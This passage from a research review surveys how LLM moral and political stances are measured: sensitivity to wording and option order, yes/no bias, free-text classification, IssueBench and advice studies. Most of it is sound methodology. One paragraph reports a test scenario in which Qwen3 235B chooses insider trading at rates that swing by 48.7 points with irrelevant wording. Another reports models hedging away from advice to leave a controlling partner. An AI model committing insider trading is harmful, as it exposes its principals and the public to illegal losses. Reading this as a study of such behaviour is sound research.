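Röttger and colleagues then added four instructions of increasing force. The mildest told the model to answer only with the label of an option, and the next added that it had to pick one. The third added that the user would otherwise lose their job, and the fourth added that the user's grandmother would also die. The two GPT-4 versions still gave few or no valid answers. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 81% of the time, and one Mistral version always did. The Llama 2 models complied with the milder instructions but not with those that included threats. The researchers argue that if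 a model takes a side only under pressure, that side is weak evidence about the model. This argument is even stronger for a default stance, because few users make such threats when they ask about tax policy.

The researchers tested wording on the two models that had answered most reliably, Mistral 7B and one version of GPT-3.5. They wrote ten nearly identical openings, such as "What is your opinion on" and "What is your view on", and changed nothing else. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass, but their positions within it moved a long way. Depending on the opening, GPT-3.5 ranged from −1.5 to −3.2 on the economic axis and from −1.9 to −4.4 on the social one. That range is wider than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, as the test's website placed them in 2020. GPT-3.5 also switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the test's 62 statements, and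 Mistral did so on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

Finally, the researchers removed the list of answer options and asked for free text, such as a blog post giving the model's opinion of a statement. They told the model to agree or disagree clearly. GPT-4 labelled the results, and its labels matched human labels almost perfectly on a sample of 200. For 19 statements with GPT-3.5 and 23 with Mistral, the majority answer changed from agreement in multiple choice to disagreement in free text, and no statement changed in the other direction.

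If the list had randomly distorted a model's settled views, the changes should have gone in both directions. The one-way pattern suggests that the list made these models more likely to agree, the writing task made them more likely to disagree, or both. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't include reversed statements, such as "The rich are not taxed highly enough" beside "The rich are too highly taxed". The same doubt also applies to its finding that both models looked more right-wing and more libertarian in free text. If a model disagrees more often, its score moves away from whichever side more of the statements favor.

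Free text didn't remove the effect of wording either. GPT-3.5 still contradicted itself across writing tasks on 13 statements, and Mistral on 10. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend testing models in ways that resemble real use, and limiting any claim about a model's views to the setting tested. (A later benchmark, IssueBench, uses realistic writing requests for this reason, and *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* reports that it found persistent biases that differ by issue.)

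These models are old, and much of the detail no longer applies. The paper's lasting contribution was to show that a model can give three different positions on the same statement in a forced answer, an unforced answer and an essay, and that a study using only one format can't detect the difference.

### Turning replies into choices

If a model's answer changes somewhat with the form of the question, a researcher can ask in several forms and average the answers. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) sets out the statistics for doing this. Its survey, MoralChoice, describes 1,367 situations, each with two possible actions. One action is clearly better in 687 of them, such as waiting for a pedestrian to cross, and neither is clearly better in the other 680. In one of those 680, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to die, and the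 options are to refuse or to assist.

A model can refuse by replying "A", "I refuse to assist in suicide" or "Refuse". Scherrer and colleagues define the probability of an action as the total probability of all the replies that express it:

P(a | x) = Σ P(s | x),

where x is the question and the sum runs over every reply s that means "I choose action a". Nobody can list all such replies, so the researchers sampled five or ten per question form, used matching rules to assign each one to an action, and took the shares.

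Scherrer and colleagues used six question forms, combining three styles with both orders of the two actions. They asked the model to answer with a letter in one style, repeat the action it preferred in another, and compare the two actions in the third. They then averaged each action's probability over the six forms, with equal weights, to get its overall probability. They note that other weights could lead to other conclusions, and that making the natural choice would require knowing how users typically ask. The same difficulty applies to the weights w(c) in the definition of a default stance.

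To tell an even split caused by indecision from one caused by the form of the question, Scherrer and colleagues use entropy, a measure of how evenly a model divides its choices:

H = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a).

For two actions, entropy is 0 when the model always makes the same choice, about 0.72 for an 80–20 split and 1 for an even split. Suppose one model is undecided about the dying mother under every question form, and another always picks whichever action is listed first. Averaged across question forms, both models choose each action half the time, so the entropy of the average is 1 for both. But within a single question form, the undecided model has an entropy of 1 and the order-driven model has an entropy of 0.

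The researchers' consistency score measures how far the answers to each form depart from the average over forms:

consistency = 1 − average over forms z of Σ P(a | z) log₂ [P(a | z) / P(a)],

where P(a) is the average. It is 1 for the undecided model and 0 for the order-driven one. The quantities are linked, because the entropy of the average always equals the average entropy within forms plus one minus the consistency. A researcher can therefore divide a model's apparent uncertainty exactly into indecision and sensitivity to the form of the question.

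Scherrer and colleagues surveyed 28 models. In the clear cases, most models chose the better action. Some of the smallest OpenAI models seemed unsure even in these cases, but they answered each form of the question confidently and gave conflicting answers across forms. In the hard cases, most models had no clear preference, but GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 did. The preferences of these four correlated at 0.75 or higher between every pair, and all four leaned strongly toward refusing to help the mother die.

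The survey's handling of refusals would cause problems in a test for drift. When a model declined to answer, the researchers prompted it not to reply that it was a language model and couldn't answer moral questions. If a model still gave no valid answer to a form of the question, they entered a probability of 0.5, which is the same mistake as recording a refusal as 50 on a rating scale.

### Option order and labels

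Averaging over question forms removes a bias only if the forms balance it. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that a prominent study had not balanced its question forms. The study gave models thousands of "Moral Machine" dilemmas, in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one group or another, and reported that most models shared human preferences such as saving more lives. Each dilemma presented its outcomes as "Case 1" and "Case 2", but the program generating the dilemmas put the outcome that spared the larger group in Case 1 about three times in four. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to value saving more lives.

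One of the tested models, Llama 2 7B, tended to choose the option labeled "Case 1". When the labels were changed to "(A)" and "(B)", it nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and almost all of its measured moral preferences reversed.

The researchers generated balanced dilemmas and tried 16 versions of the prompt, changing labels, order, punctuation and other details that shouldn't matter. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in this part of the study, changed its answer in 19% of dilemmas when the two outcomes swapped places and in 20% when the labels became letters. It gave the same answer to all 16 versions in 12.6% of dilemmas, and Llama 3 8B did so in 1.3%.

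The answers were more consistent than the 12.6% suggests. A model that gave its usual answer 88% of the time, independently in each version, would give 16 identical answers in only about 13% of dilemmas. The models also sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.6, so some answers would have changed even if the prompt hadn't. Still, Oh and Demberg's conclusion that the earlier preferences were unreliable seems right, since the imbalance alone could produce them. Llama 3.1 70B was most consistent about saving more lives and saving people over pets. In cases with no dilemma, where one option killed people and the other spared them, models generally chose correctly across the different prompts.

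### Separating a stance from the pull of the answer

When a model answers "yes" to a moral question, the answer may reflect approval of the act, a bias toward the word "yes", or a bias toward the first option listed. Researchers often check by also asking the opposite question. A model with a settled view should answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. If it gives the same answer to both, this check doesn't show why.

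Asking each of the two questions in both printed orders gives more information. In this made-up example, a researcher asks a model about one act in four ways.

| Question | Option listed first | Chance of "yes" | Chance of the approving answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | Yes | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Do you approve? | No | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Do you oppose? | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Do you oppose? | No | 0.30 | 0.70 |

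The last column makes all four rows comparable by counting "no" to "Do you oppose?" as approval. Its average, 0.65, is the model's stance. Approval averages 0.70 when "yes" is the approving answer and 0.60 when "no" is. These averages are 0.05 above and below the stance, so the pull of "yes" is 0.05. Approval averages 0.75 when the approving answer comes first, as in the top and bottom rows, and 0.55 when it comes second. These averages are 0.10 above and below the stance, so the pull of the first position is 0.10.

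These numbers reproduce the table. For example, when the question is "Do you approve?" and "yes" is listed first, both pulls favour approval, and 0.65 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.80. A researcher who used only that version would overstate approval by 15 points. One who asked both questions but always listed "yes" first would find approval rates 0.30 apart and might attribute the gap to a bias toward "yes", although position accounts for two-thirds of it.

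Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, used this design on a large scale. The study covers 20 established dilemmas about topics such as sacrificing one person for others, redistributing money and assisting a suicide. In each, one course of action follows from weighing costs and benefits and the other from a moral rule. Huang sent 1.35 million separate requests to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, run at various reasoning settings for a total of 23 configurations. The main analysis uses 18 of the dilemmas, leaving out two about veterinary cases that triggered refusals from some providers. The large number of requests makes the estimates for these 18 dilemmas precise, but it can't show how a model would respond to other dilemmas.

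Even a crossed yes/no design can't distinguish a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for giving an affirmative verdict, whatever word expresses it. Huang therefore also asked models to reply with a letter, where A meant yes in half the prompts and B meant yes in the other half, and varied the question and the printed order as before. If a model still favours whichever letter means yes, Huang calls this attachment to the affirmative verdict.

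Huang reports each effect as the full difference between paired conditions, on a scale from −1 to +1. The pulls in the table would be 0.10 and 0.20 on this scale. Some real ones were much larger. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off, when "yes" came first, choosing the cost-benefit course was 91 points less common if "yes" expressed that choice than if "no" did. A gap that large is possible only if the model answered "no" at least 91% of the time on average, both when asked whether it approved and when asked whether it opposed. Of the total of −0.91, the word "no" accounted for 0.70 and the later position for 0.21. (Huang couldn't decode all of this configuration's answers, so the exact figures are less certain than the direction.)

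GPT-5.6 Luna with no reasoning looked consistent when it answered opposite questions, with a gap of only −0.08. But when it answered with letters, it had a verdict effect of +0.42, the largest in the study. A bias toward affirmative verdicts and a bias against the printed word "yes" could cancel out in the ordinary test, making the model appear consistent despite having both.

The +0.42 depends on how Huang reversed the question, though. In the main design, Huang changed only the word "approve" to "oppose". In a follow-up, Huang rewrote the whole question so that "yes" endorsed one course of action in one version and the alternative in the other. Luna's verdict effect fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, and the uncertainty ranges included zero. The large effect may therefore come partly from how Luna handles "approve" and "oppose", which aren't perfect opposites because a person can do neither.

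Huang found at least one effect distinguishable from zero in every configuration. Each configuration had several effects, and there was no correction for the number of comparisons, so a few small effects may be due to chance, but chance can't explain those of 0.70 and 0.42. The effects didn't shrink steadily as models got newer. Reasoning reduced some of them. It moved Sonnet 4.5's gap 70 points closer to zero and, at the highest setting, halved Luna's verdict effect to 0.22. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, it removed most of the effect of position, but not clearly most of the effect of the word. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had small effects throughout.

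### Where these pulls matter most

A bias that barely affects a model's answers to easy questions can decide its answers to hard ones. Huang describes this with a logistic curve. If θ is the model's stance on a dilemma, m the strength of the pull and s the model's indecision, the chances of choosing the cost-benefit course are

p₊ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + m)/s)) and p₋ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − m)/s)),

when the pull works for that course and against it. Take m = 0.2 and s = 0.2. On a dilemma where the model is exactly balanced (θ = 0), the chances are 73% and 27%, a gap of 46 points. Where it strongly favours the cost-benefit course (θ = 0.8), they are 99% and 95%.

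A test made up of easy cases will therefore make almost any model look robust. Huang found small average effects in two models, but for different reasons. GPT-5.4 mini was close to a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and its answers still hardly changed, so it was robust to these changes. Gemini 3 Flash was close to a tie on only three, and the curve suggests it had sizeable biases toward "no" and toward the first option that were mostly hidden because it strongly favored one answer on most dilemmas.

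Averaging over balanced forms of a question can also fail when a model's bias toward one response is very strong. A model that answers "no" to everything always gives the approving answer to "Do you oppose?" and never to "Do you approve?", so its average is 0.5 on every dilemma, whatever view it would express in an essay.

### Agreement between free text and graded ratings

Huang also measured each stance in two ways that avoid yes/no answers. In the first, the model rated how acceptable one course of action was and, in a separate request, how acceptable the alternative was. Huang converted both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the second from the first, which gives a stance between −1 and +1. For example, ratings of 7 and 3 out of 10 give 0.4. Huang averaged over 24 versions, which varied the length of the scale, which end came first, the course being rated, and whether the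 question asked what was acceptable, what was right or what the person should do. The typical spread between versions was 0.14, much smaller than the largest biases in the yes/no answers.

For the other measure, the model wrote its decision in its own words, and a second model recorded which course the first had chosen. Huang used recorders from two model families. The two families agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both scored, and they never recorded opposite choices when both found a clear choice.

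For each configuration, Huang correlated the free-text stance with the graded stance across the dilemmas, and did the same for free text and the balanced yes/no answers. The median correlation was 0.87 in both cases. These results are good evidence that the models had fairly stable positions on these dilemmas, and that much of the disagreement between formats came from the formats.

Röttger and colleagues, by contrast, found that free text reversed the majority answer on about a third of statements. But they compared free text with a list without balancing, whereas Huang compared it with balanced ratings and yes/no answers. A pull toward "agree" would produce one-way reversals like those Röttger and colleagues found, and balanced questions would cancel it. The two studies also used models several generations apart, and political slogans may be harder to answer consistently than detailed dilemmas,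 so balancing probably isn't the whole explanation.

A correlation of 0.87 shows that dilemmas with high scores on one measure tend to have high scores on the other, but the scores themselves can differ. If every free-text score were 0.3 higher than the graded score, the correlation would be perfect, yet a model at −0.1 on the graded measure would be at +0.2 on the free-text measure, on the opposite side of neutral. This matters for measuring drift because a movement index requires the model's position on the same scale that users answer on.

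The free-text prompts also pushed for a decision. One told the model that it had to decide and should name a single course of action. Both recorders found a clear choice in 97.5% of responses, but this doesn't measure how often the model would choose in ordinary conversations, where it can lay out the considerations and stop. Adding a neutral option, as some tests of value rankings do, would better measure how often the model declines to choose.

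Ratings also depend on format. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) compared the preferences that models gave for different political groups with those of real people. Adding one line that explained what the ends of the scale meant changed the size and direction of the political differences, and moved them closer to the human pattern in all six comparisons. If users see a scale with labelled ends, the model should get the same labels.

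### Wording that shouldn't matter and facts that should

Some changes in a model's answers reflect its moral stance rather than error. A person who would let a stranger wait for medicine might break the law to get it for their daughter. If a model's answers also depend on who needs the medicine, researchers who average out that difference will miss part of the model's moral stance.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the two by changing the content of a dilemma while averaging over its form. They took 302 of the hard MoralChoice scenarios, including one in which killing a gang's leader is the only way to save hostages. They then wrote up to three variations of each. One spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the suffering vividly, and the third replaced strangers with someone close, such as the decision-maker's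 family. For each version, they used MoralChoice's six question forms and sampled ten replies per form. The effect of a variation is then

shift = P(break the rule | variation) − P(break the rule | original),

with both probabilities averaged over the forms.

Across 22 models, most shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points, and nearly all went toward breaking the rule. Spelling out the benefits shifted the models most on average. Models that followed rules more strictly in the original scenarios shifted about as much as the others. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios found shifts in the same direction, but the effects ranked differently by size. People shifted most when the person at risk was close to them (12 points), slightly less when the suffering was vivid (11 points), and least when the text spelled out the benefits (8 points).

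Only the change from strangers to family clearly alters the facts. The other two variations mostly change emphasis, since the hostages in the original scenario were presumably frightened too. Whether a description of their screams should affect the decision is a disputed moral question, so a researcher can't sort every change into relevant facts and irrelevant wording without taking a position on it. Sauter and Schirmer also didn't test the effect of adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length, so some of the shift might come from the extra text alone. The shift's consistent direction makes it less likely that the extra text explains most of it.

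Irrelevant details can greatly change a model's answers. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) used a published scenario in which an AI system has an opportunity for insider trading. The study changed the names of the company, manager, stock and software tools, along with the formatting and sentence structure, but kept the decision and its trade-offs the same. Qwen3 235B's rate of insider trading varied by 48.7 percentage points across versions. With 300 samples per version, sampling error could account for only a few of those points. Other models rejected insider trading in every version, but according to the study, they may have learned to recognise the scenario and might be less consistent in a new one.

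A practical way to measure drift is to treat a change in the facts as a new item and a change in wording as a new condition for the same item. "Should I help my mother die?" and "Should the law allow assisted dying?" are then separate items, each with its own model position and user ratings. Answers to different phrasings of either question belong in the average for that item. Versions that differ in emphasis don't fit either category well, so it seems safer to report them separately than to average them in.

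### Phrasing compared with differences between models

Some recent evidence suggests that phrasing hardly matters. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave seven models three political questionnaires, including the Political Compass, using ten prompt openings derived from the paraphrases in Röttger and colleagues' study. Depending on the scale, differences between models explained 90% to 98% of the variance in scores, and differences between openings explained less than 2%.

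The share of variance due to phrasing depends on how much the models differ from each other, as well as on how much phrasing moves each one. Suppose two models average −6 and +2 on the economic axis across two openings. One opening moves both models 0.5 to the left of their averages, and the other moves both 0.5 to the right. The variance between models is 16 and the variance from phrasing is 0.25, so differences between models account for 98% of the variance. If the averages were −6 and −5 and phrasing had the same effect, the variance between models would also be 0.25, and each source would account for half.

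Like the foundation scores discussed earlier, these totals can hide opposite changes on individual questions. Sakhawat and colleagues varied only the text before each statement, because rewording the statements in a standard questionnaire can make its scores invalid. That is a sound reason when comparing models on the questionnaire, but the study doesn't show whether models would respond the same way to users, who would ask in their own words.

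Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, used the same ten paraphrases but looked for differences within each of four small open models. Phrasing had a statistically significant effect on the models' economic scores, while sampling settings such as temperature made almost no difference. This is consistent with Sakhawat and colleagues' result, because wording can reliably shift a model's scores and still leave them far from another model's.

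Results for separate issues fall between these extremes. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) asked models to vote on motions from two national parliaments. Paraphrasing the prompt sometimes reversed the votes of smaller models, but larger models were stable, and the overall political pattern held in every version. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, comparing a direct question with four other ways of asking. The stance was the same across all five in 118 of 216 model-issue pairs (55%). Some of these methods, such as using another language or presenting an opposing argument, changed much more than the wording, so the remaining 45% overstates the effect of wording alone.

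A study's conclusion can reverse depending on what the study varies. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) used system prompts to assign models a political ideology. The assigned context explained 88% to 96% of the variance in scores, while the choice of model explained less than 3%. Those prompts fall outside ordinary use as defined here, so the study shows how easily an operator can change a model's politics, not how unstable its defaults are.

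Sakhawat and colleagues' finding therefore supports using a few phrasings to compare models' overall lean, but not inferring one model's position on assisted dying from a single prompt. The evidence from Röttger and colleagues, Oh and Demberg, and Huang applies to that second use.

For that purpose, researchers need to measure the variation for each question separately. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) calculates three standard deviations per question: across ten repeated samples of the same prompt, across 30 versions of the prompt at temperature zero, and across the average answers of different models. When refusals leave fewer than two valid answers among the repeated samples, the paper treats their standard deviation as undefined, because entering zero would make a model that always refuses look perfectly stable.

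In a test for drift, variation from wording matters most when it is large relative to the distance between the users and the model. Suppose the model's answers have a standard deviation of 8 points across phrasings. If users start at 55 and the model averages 80, nearly every phrasing puts the model above them, so the predicted direction of drift hardly depends on the wording. If users start at 62 and the model averages 66, roughly three phrasings in ten would put the model below them (assuming a bell-shaped spread), and users who asked in those ways would get answers that pulled them down instead of up.

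## Stances expressed in free text and conversation

Most people who use a chatbot never ask for its opinion, but its reply to a request for a speech about carbon emissions or help with a quarrel over money may still favour one side. To measure such stances, researchers collect realistic requests and a model's replies, label the position in each reply, and check whether the labels for each issue mostly agree. The labeller, called a stance classifier, can be a person but is usually a second model.

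### From real requests to a stance

In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) built a very large test of this kind. They started with 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. After some filtering, they used GPT-4 to pick out about 32,100 messages that touched on politics. They then used a program to group these by subject and turned the usable groups into 212 issues, such as the legalization of marijuana, the Yugoslav Wars and domestic violence.

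About 8,700 of the political messages asked for writing help. Four graduate students replaced the issue in each message with a blank and removed any words that favoured a side. For example, a request for a "positive poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became a request for a "poeem" about whatever filled the blank, with the misspelling kept. This produced 3,916 different templates.

Each issue has a neutral framing ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one ("capitalism being bad"). Combining the templates, issues and framings gives 2,490,576 prompts. The researchers used 1,000 of the templates to test ten models from 2024 and 2025. They later found that 250 templates with one reply each would have given almost the same results.

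The classifier labelled each reply "only pro", "mostly pro", "neutral", "mostly con", "only con" or "refusal". "Mostly" means the reply overwhelmingly supports one side but briefly mentions the other. If at least half of a model's replies on an issue had the same label, the researchers counted that label as the model's majority stance on the issue. The table shows the number of issues on which GPT-4o-mini had each majority stance.

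| Framing | Only pro | Mostly pro | Neutral | Mostly con | Only con | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 12 | 55 | 69 | 20 | 24 | 0 | 180 |
| Positive | 90 | 77 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 179 |
| Negative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 86 | 111 | 0 | 197 |

With neutral framing, GPT-4o-mini had a majority stance on 180 of the 212 issues. That stance was neutral on 69 issues and leaned to one side on 111, just over half of the total. The model almost always wrote neutrally about the ethics of abortion, favourably about gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions, and unfavourably about domestic violence. The other models had majority stances on 156 to 174 issues.

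The 50% rule can miss a strong lean. If 45% of replies are "only pro" and 45% are "mostly pro", no label has a majority, although 90% of the replies are favourable. The rule also treats a 51% majority and a 99% majority alike, so a test for drift should keep the share of replies with each label.

Röttger and colleagues kept more of this information when they compared models with US voters on 20 issues. They subtracted the share of unfavourable replies from the share of favourable ones, and did the same with voters' yes/no answers on a polling website. On 17 issues, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty, at −0.04, while the models scored about −0.5. Voters had to choose a side, so a score of −0.5 among them would mean 75% against and 25% in favour, but a model could get the same score by opposing the death penalty in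 half its replies and staying neutral in the rest.

The ten models' stances were very similar on nearly all issues. The clearest exceptions were on Chinese politics, where Qwen and DeepSeek were less critical than the other models. A test for drift that compares users of two rival chatbots could therefore miss drift in both groups, because both may receive much the same views.

### How realistic the requests are

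The positive and negative framings show how a model responds when asked for one side of an issue. GPT-4o-mini usually complied, with a favourable majority on 167 positively framed issues and an unfavourable majority on 197 negatively framed ones. Default stances still had some effect. Across the ten models, the more often a model wrote only favourable texts about a neutrally framed issue, the less often it wrote only unfavourable ones when asked to (a correlation of −0.58).

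*Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) argues that one-sided writing requests mostly measure whether a model follows instructions. That seems right, so the neutrally framed requests are the best guide to a model's default stance. But some of them aren't very neutral, because they name things most people favour, such as "helping the homeless" and "environmental sustainability". A human writer asked for a blog post about either would probably praise it too. A phrase such as "a carbon tax that raises fuel prices" would give the model more reason to mention objections.

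The templates are realistic, but they don't represent the full mix of requests that users send. The students removed one-sided wording, which real users often include. The researchers also merged identical templates, so a common request for an essay counts no more than a request for "a very bad and chaotic rap". To estimate a default stance as defined here, a researcher would weight each kind of request by how often users make it. The source of the requests also matters. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, GPT-5.4 mini's measured lean differed between templates and requests another model wrote, possibly because the model-written requests drew more hedged replies.

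### When the classifier is wrong

The IssueBench classifier was Llama 3.1 70B. Röttger and colleagues checked its labels by hand on 500 texts from a pilot study and later on 900 of the ten models' final replies. In the second check, the classifier confused "only" with "mostly" on the same side of an issue 126 times, but confused favourable with unfavourable texts just five times.

If a model writes 100 favourable texts about an issue and the classifier labels 25 of them "mostly pro" instead of "only pro", all 100 still count as favourable. The mistake can still affect the movement index, which depends on how far the model is from its users as well as on which side. If the classifier instead labels 25 of the texts as unfavourable, the difference between the favourable and unfavourable shares falls from 1.0 to 0.5. With more than 50 such mistakes, the model would seem to oppose something it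 supports, and the test would predict drift in the wrong direction.

Neutral texts were harder to classify. In the second check, the classifier labelled 34 of 157 as taking a side, 22 in favour and 12 against. At that rate, a model that wrote only neutral texts would seem to take a side in 22% of its replies, and to be in favour in 65% of those. In the first check, the classifier mislabelled 39 of 93 neutral texts, slightly more of them as against than in favour. Because the errors leaned in different directions in the two checks, researchers can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount.

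They can correct the engagement rate if they know how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake. Let m be the share of replies that it labels as taking a side, s the share of truly one-sided texts that it labels this way, and f the share of neutral texts that it wrongly labels this way. Leaving refusals aside, the corrected engagement rate is

E = (m − f) / (s − f).

In the second check, s was about 0.95 and f about 0.22. A measured rate of 30% would therefore correspond to a true rate of about 11%. This correction assumes error rates are the same for every issue, so a careful study would label some texts by hand for each item in the test.

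Classifier mistakes also make free text look less stable. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found more variation between repeated runs in free text than in multiple choice. It attributes this partly to the greater freedom of the replies and partly to the extra step of a model judging them. Running the classifier several times on the same reply would show how much of the variation comes from the judging.

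### Longer answers and growing pressure

The same model may emphasize different moral considerations to a user who wants a quick answer than to one who wants a detailed discussion. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short and long answers from five small model families, in versions with and without assistant training.

For the short answers, each model chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone should disclose a health condition. Each action came with a list of values it supported, such as honesty or privacy. The researchers scored the values with a method designed to rate players in team games. When a model chose an action, the ratings of that action's values rose and the ratings of the other action's values fell.

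For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about a dilemma, starting with those that reflected the values they preferred most. GPT-4o then identified the values in each argument. A value scored high if it tended to appear early.

The scores from short and long answers were only weakly correlated, though assistant training improved the match somewhat. Scores from answers with 10 and 20 arguments were closer to each other than to scores from answers with five. A second set of questions, about public issues such as crime and automation, gave less consistent results than the everyday dilemmas.

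Some of the mismatch may be noise. If repeated short answers give scores that correlate at r₁, and repeated long answers give scores that correlate at r₂, then

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂).

If the two scores have reliabilities of r₁ = 0.8 and r₂ = 0.5, even identical underlying preferences would produce an observed correlation of only 0.63. The long answers of one model, OLMo 7B, agreed poorly with each other, so they couldn't have matched its short answers well. The two scores also measure different things, since an argument can come first because it is the most obvious. The researchers also told the models to order their arguments by preference, so the long answers were not spontaneous. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the much larger models that most people use.

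Conversations can also push a model to take a stance. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) puts eight models through 20 political role-plays with four stages each. In one, the model plays a parent whose daughter captains a sports team and feels the team's rules on gender are unfair but is afraid to say so. Over the four stages, the model must describe the character's thoughts and feelings, respond to conflicting loyalties, say what is non-negotiable under a deadline, and say what the character sacrificed.

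Three judge models scored how strongly each reply committed to a position, from 0 (none) to 5 (a strong stance with a promise to act). The average rose from 3.08 for direct political questions to 4.47 in the role-plays, and peaked at 4.75 in the third stage. Political direction changed much less. On a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left), the average change between the first and last stages was 0.61 points, and no model moved more than 8.5 points.

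Pressure therefore seems to affect how firmly a model takes a position more than which position it takes, at least in its overall political lean. This gives some support to measuring a model's direction from opening questions alone. But averages over 20 scenarios can hide reversals on single issues, and paraphrasing the scenario changed the scores more in later stages. Role-play also falls outside ordinary use as defined here, because the prompt gives the model a character.

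The judges' own lean makes the left–right scores harder to interpret. Seven of the models averaged between 25 and 39, while Grok averaged −8, too close to zero to count as a clear lean. But when Khetan and Khetan gave the judges a deliberately balanced reply, it scored 15.5 on average. If the judges added that much to every reply, the seven models' corrected averages would be between about 9 and 23. A single balanced reply is too little evidence for a precise correction, but every study that uses a model as a judge should include such checks.

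### Verdicts and reasons on real dilemmas

People discuss many moral questions with chatbots that political essays and role-plays don't cover. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Moral Dilemma Dataset, a collection of everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, a parent of two who could afford to pay for a brother's graduate school asks whether it is acceptable to refuse.

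Models may have seen these posts in training, and they tend to side with the narrator. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post without the forum's style, and dropped any post that it could still link to the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, each with a written reason. Ten models then judged every dilemma as many times as people had. For each one, the researchers calculated

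gap = |share of people who found the act acceptable − share of the model's verdicts that did|.

The average gap was 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. The gap was small when people agreed and rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models on the most divided dilemmas. If people split evenly, a gap of 0.34 means the model gave one verdict 84% of the time. In an earlier version of the paper, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025) reported that this verdict was usually "acceptable".

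Russo and colleagues treat the gap as a failure to represent human disagreement, but it is useful for a test of drift. When people are divided on a dilemma and the model nearly always gives the same verdict, many users have room to move toward that verdict. If the model reproduced the human split exactly, it would have no single position for users to approach.

The reasons showed a similar pattern. The researchers sorted the values mentioned in them into 60 categories. The ten most common made up 81.6% of the values models mentioned, but 35.2% of those people mentioned. Nine values appeared in both top tens. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% for models and 5.5% for people. Part of this difference is unsurprising, because the human reasons came from many individuals, while the models' reasons came from ten systems asked repeatedly. A single person who judged hundreds of dilemmas might also return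 to a few values. Still, a user who regularly asks a chatbot for advice gets it from a single source, and may come to see family disputes as questions of autonomy even if the chatbot's verdicts vary.

### What advice permits or leaves unsaid

Researchers asked the models in the Moral Dilemma Dataset for explicit verdicts. A model that isn't asked for a verdict can still convey a view through the actions it suggests. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) gave four low-cost models 11,565 posts from a Reddit relationship-advice forum, without adding a question or instruction, and compared each reply with the highest-voted suitable comment on the post.

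In one post, a woman describes a husband who monitors her phone, criticises her friendships and times her trips to the grocery store. The top commenter calls this controlling, tells her she doesn't need his permission to live her life and advises her to start planning to leave. GPT-4.1-nano acknowledges her frustration and suggests couples counselling and an open conversation about boundaries. Both suggestions assume that the relationship will continue, but the reply doesn't explicitly say that she should stay, so a classifier built to detect explicit verdicts might label it neutral.

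Van Nuenen counted phrases about leaving and staying and calculated a "leave ratio", which was 0.58 for the top comments and between 0.20 and 0.40 for the models. The comments also contained about five times as much language permitting an action ("you can leave") as language affirming feelings or general rights ("you deserve better"). In the models' replies, affirming language was about four times as common as permitting language.

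To test whether the models had failed to notice the harm, van Nuenen had them sort the posts into categories in a separate task. All four chose a harm-related category for 891 posts, yet the leave ratio in their advice on these posts was 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the forum. The models gave more direct advice when asked to reply as forum members would. This shrank the gap in leave language by 38%, which suggests that their caution is partly a default.

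The gap was largest on 153 posts where at least 70% of suitable comments used leave-oriented language. Top comments on these posts had a leave ratio of 0.87, while the models' ratios ranged from 0.34 to 0.57. Van Nuenen argues that the models suppress directive advice however clear the case is. But selecting posts where people often recommended leaving is bound to raise the human ratio, which explains part of the larger gap. The models' ratios were also 0.14 to 0.20 higher on these posts than their averages over all posts, so they did respond to the more serious cases, though less than the forum did.

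Reddit is also an unusual standard, because its voting system rewards blunt advice, as van Nuenen acknowledges. The study is therefore better evidence of how the models advise than of how they should advise. It supports adding items about actions, such as "Someone whose partner monitors their phone should leave", to a test for drift. Users could come to disagree with that statement after many conversations in which the model always suggested talking first and never discussed leaving.

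### What developers' tests can detect

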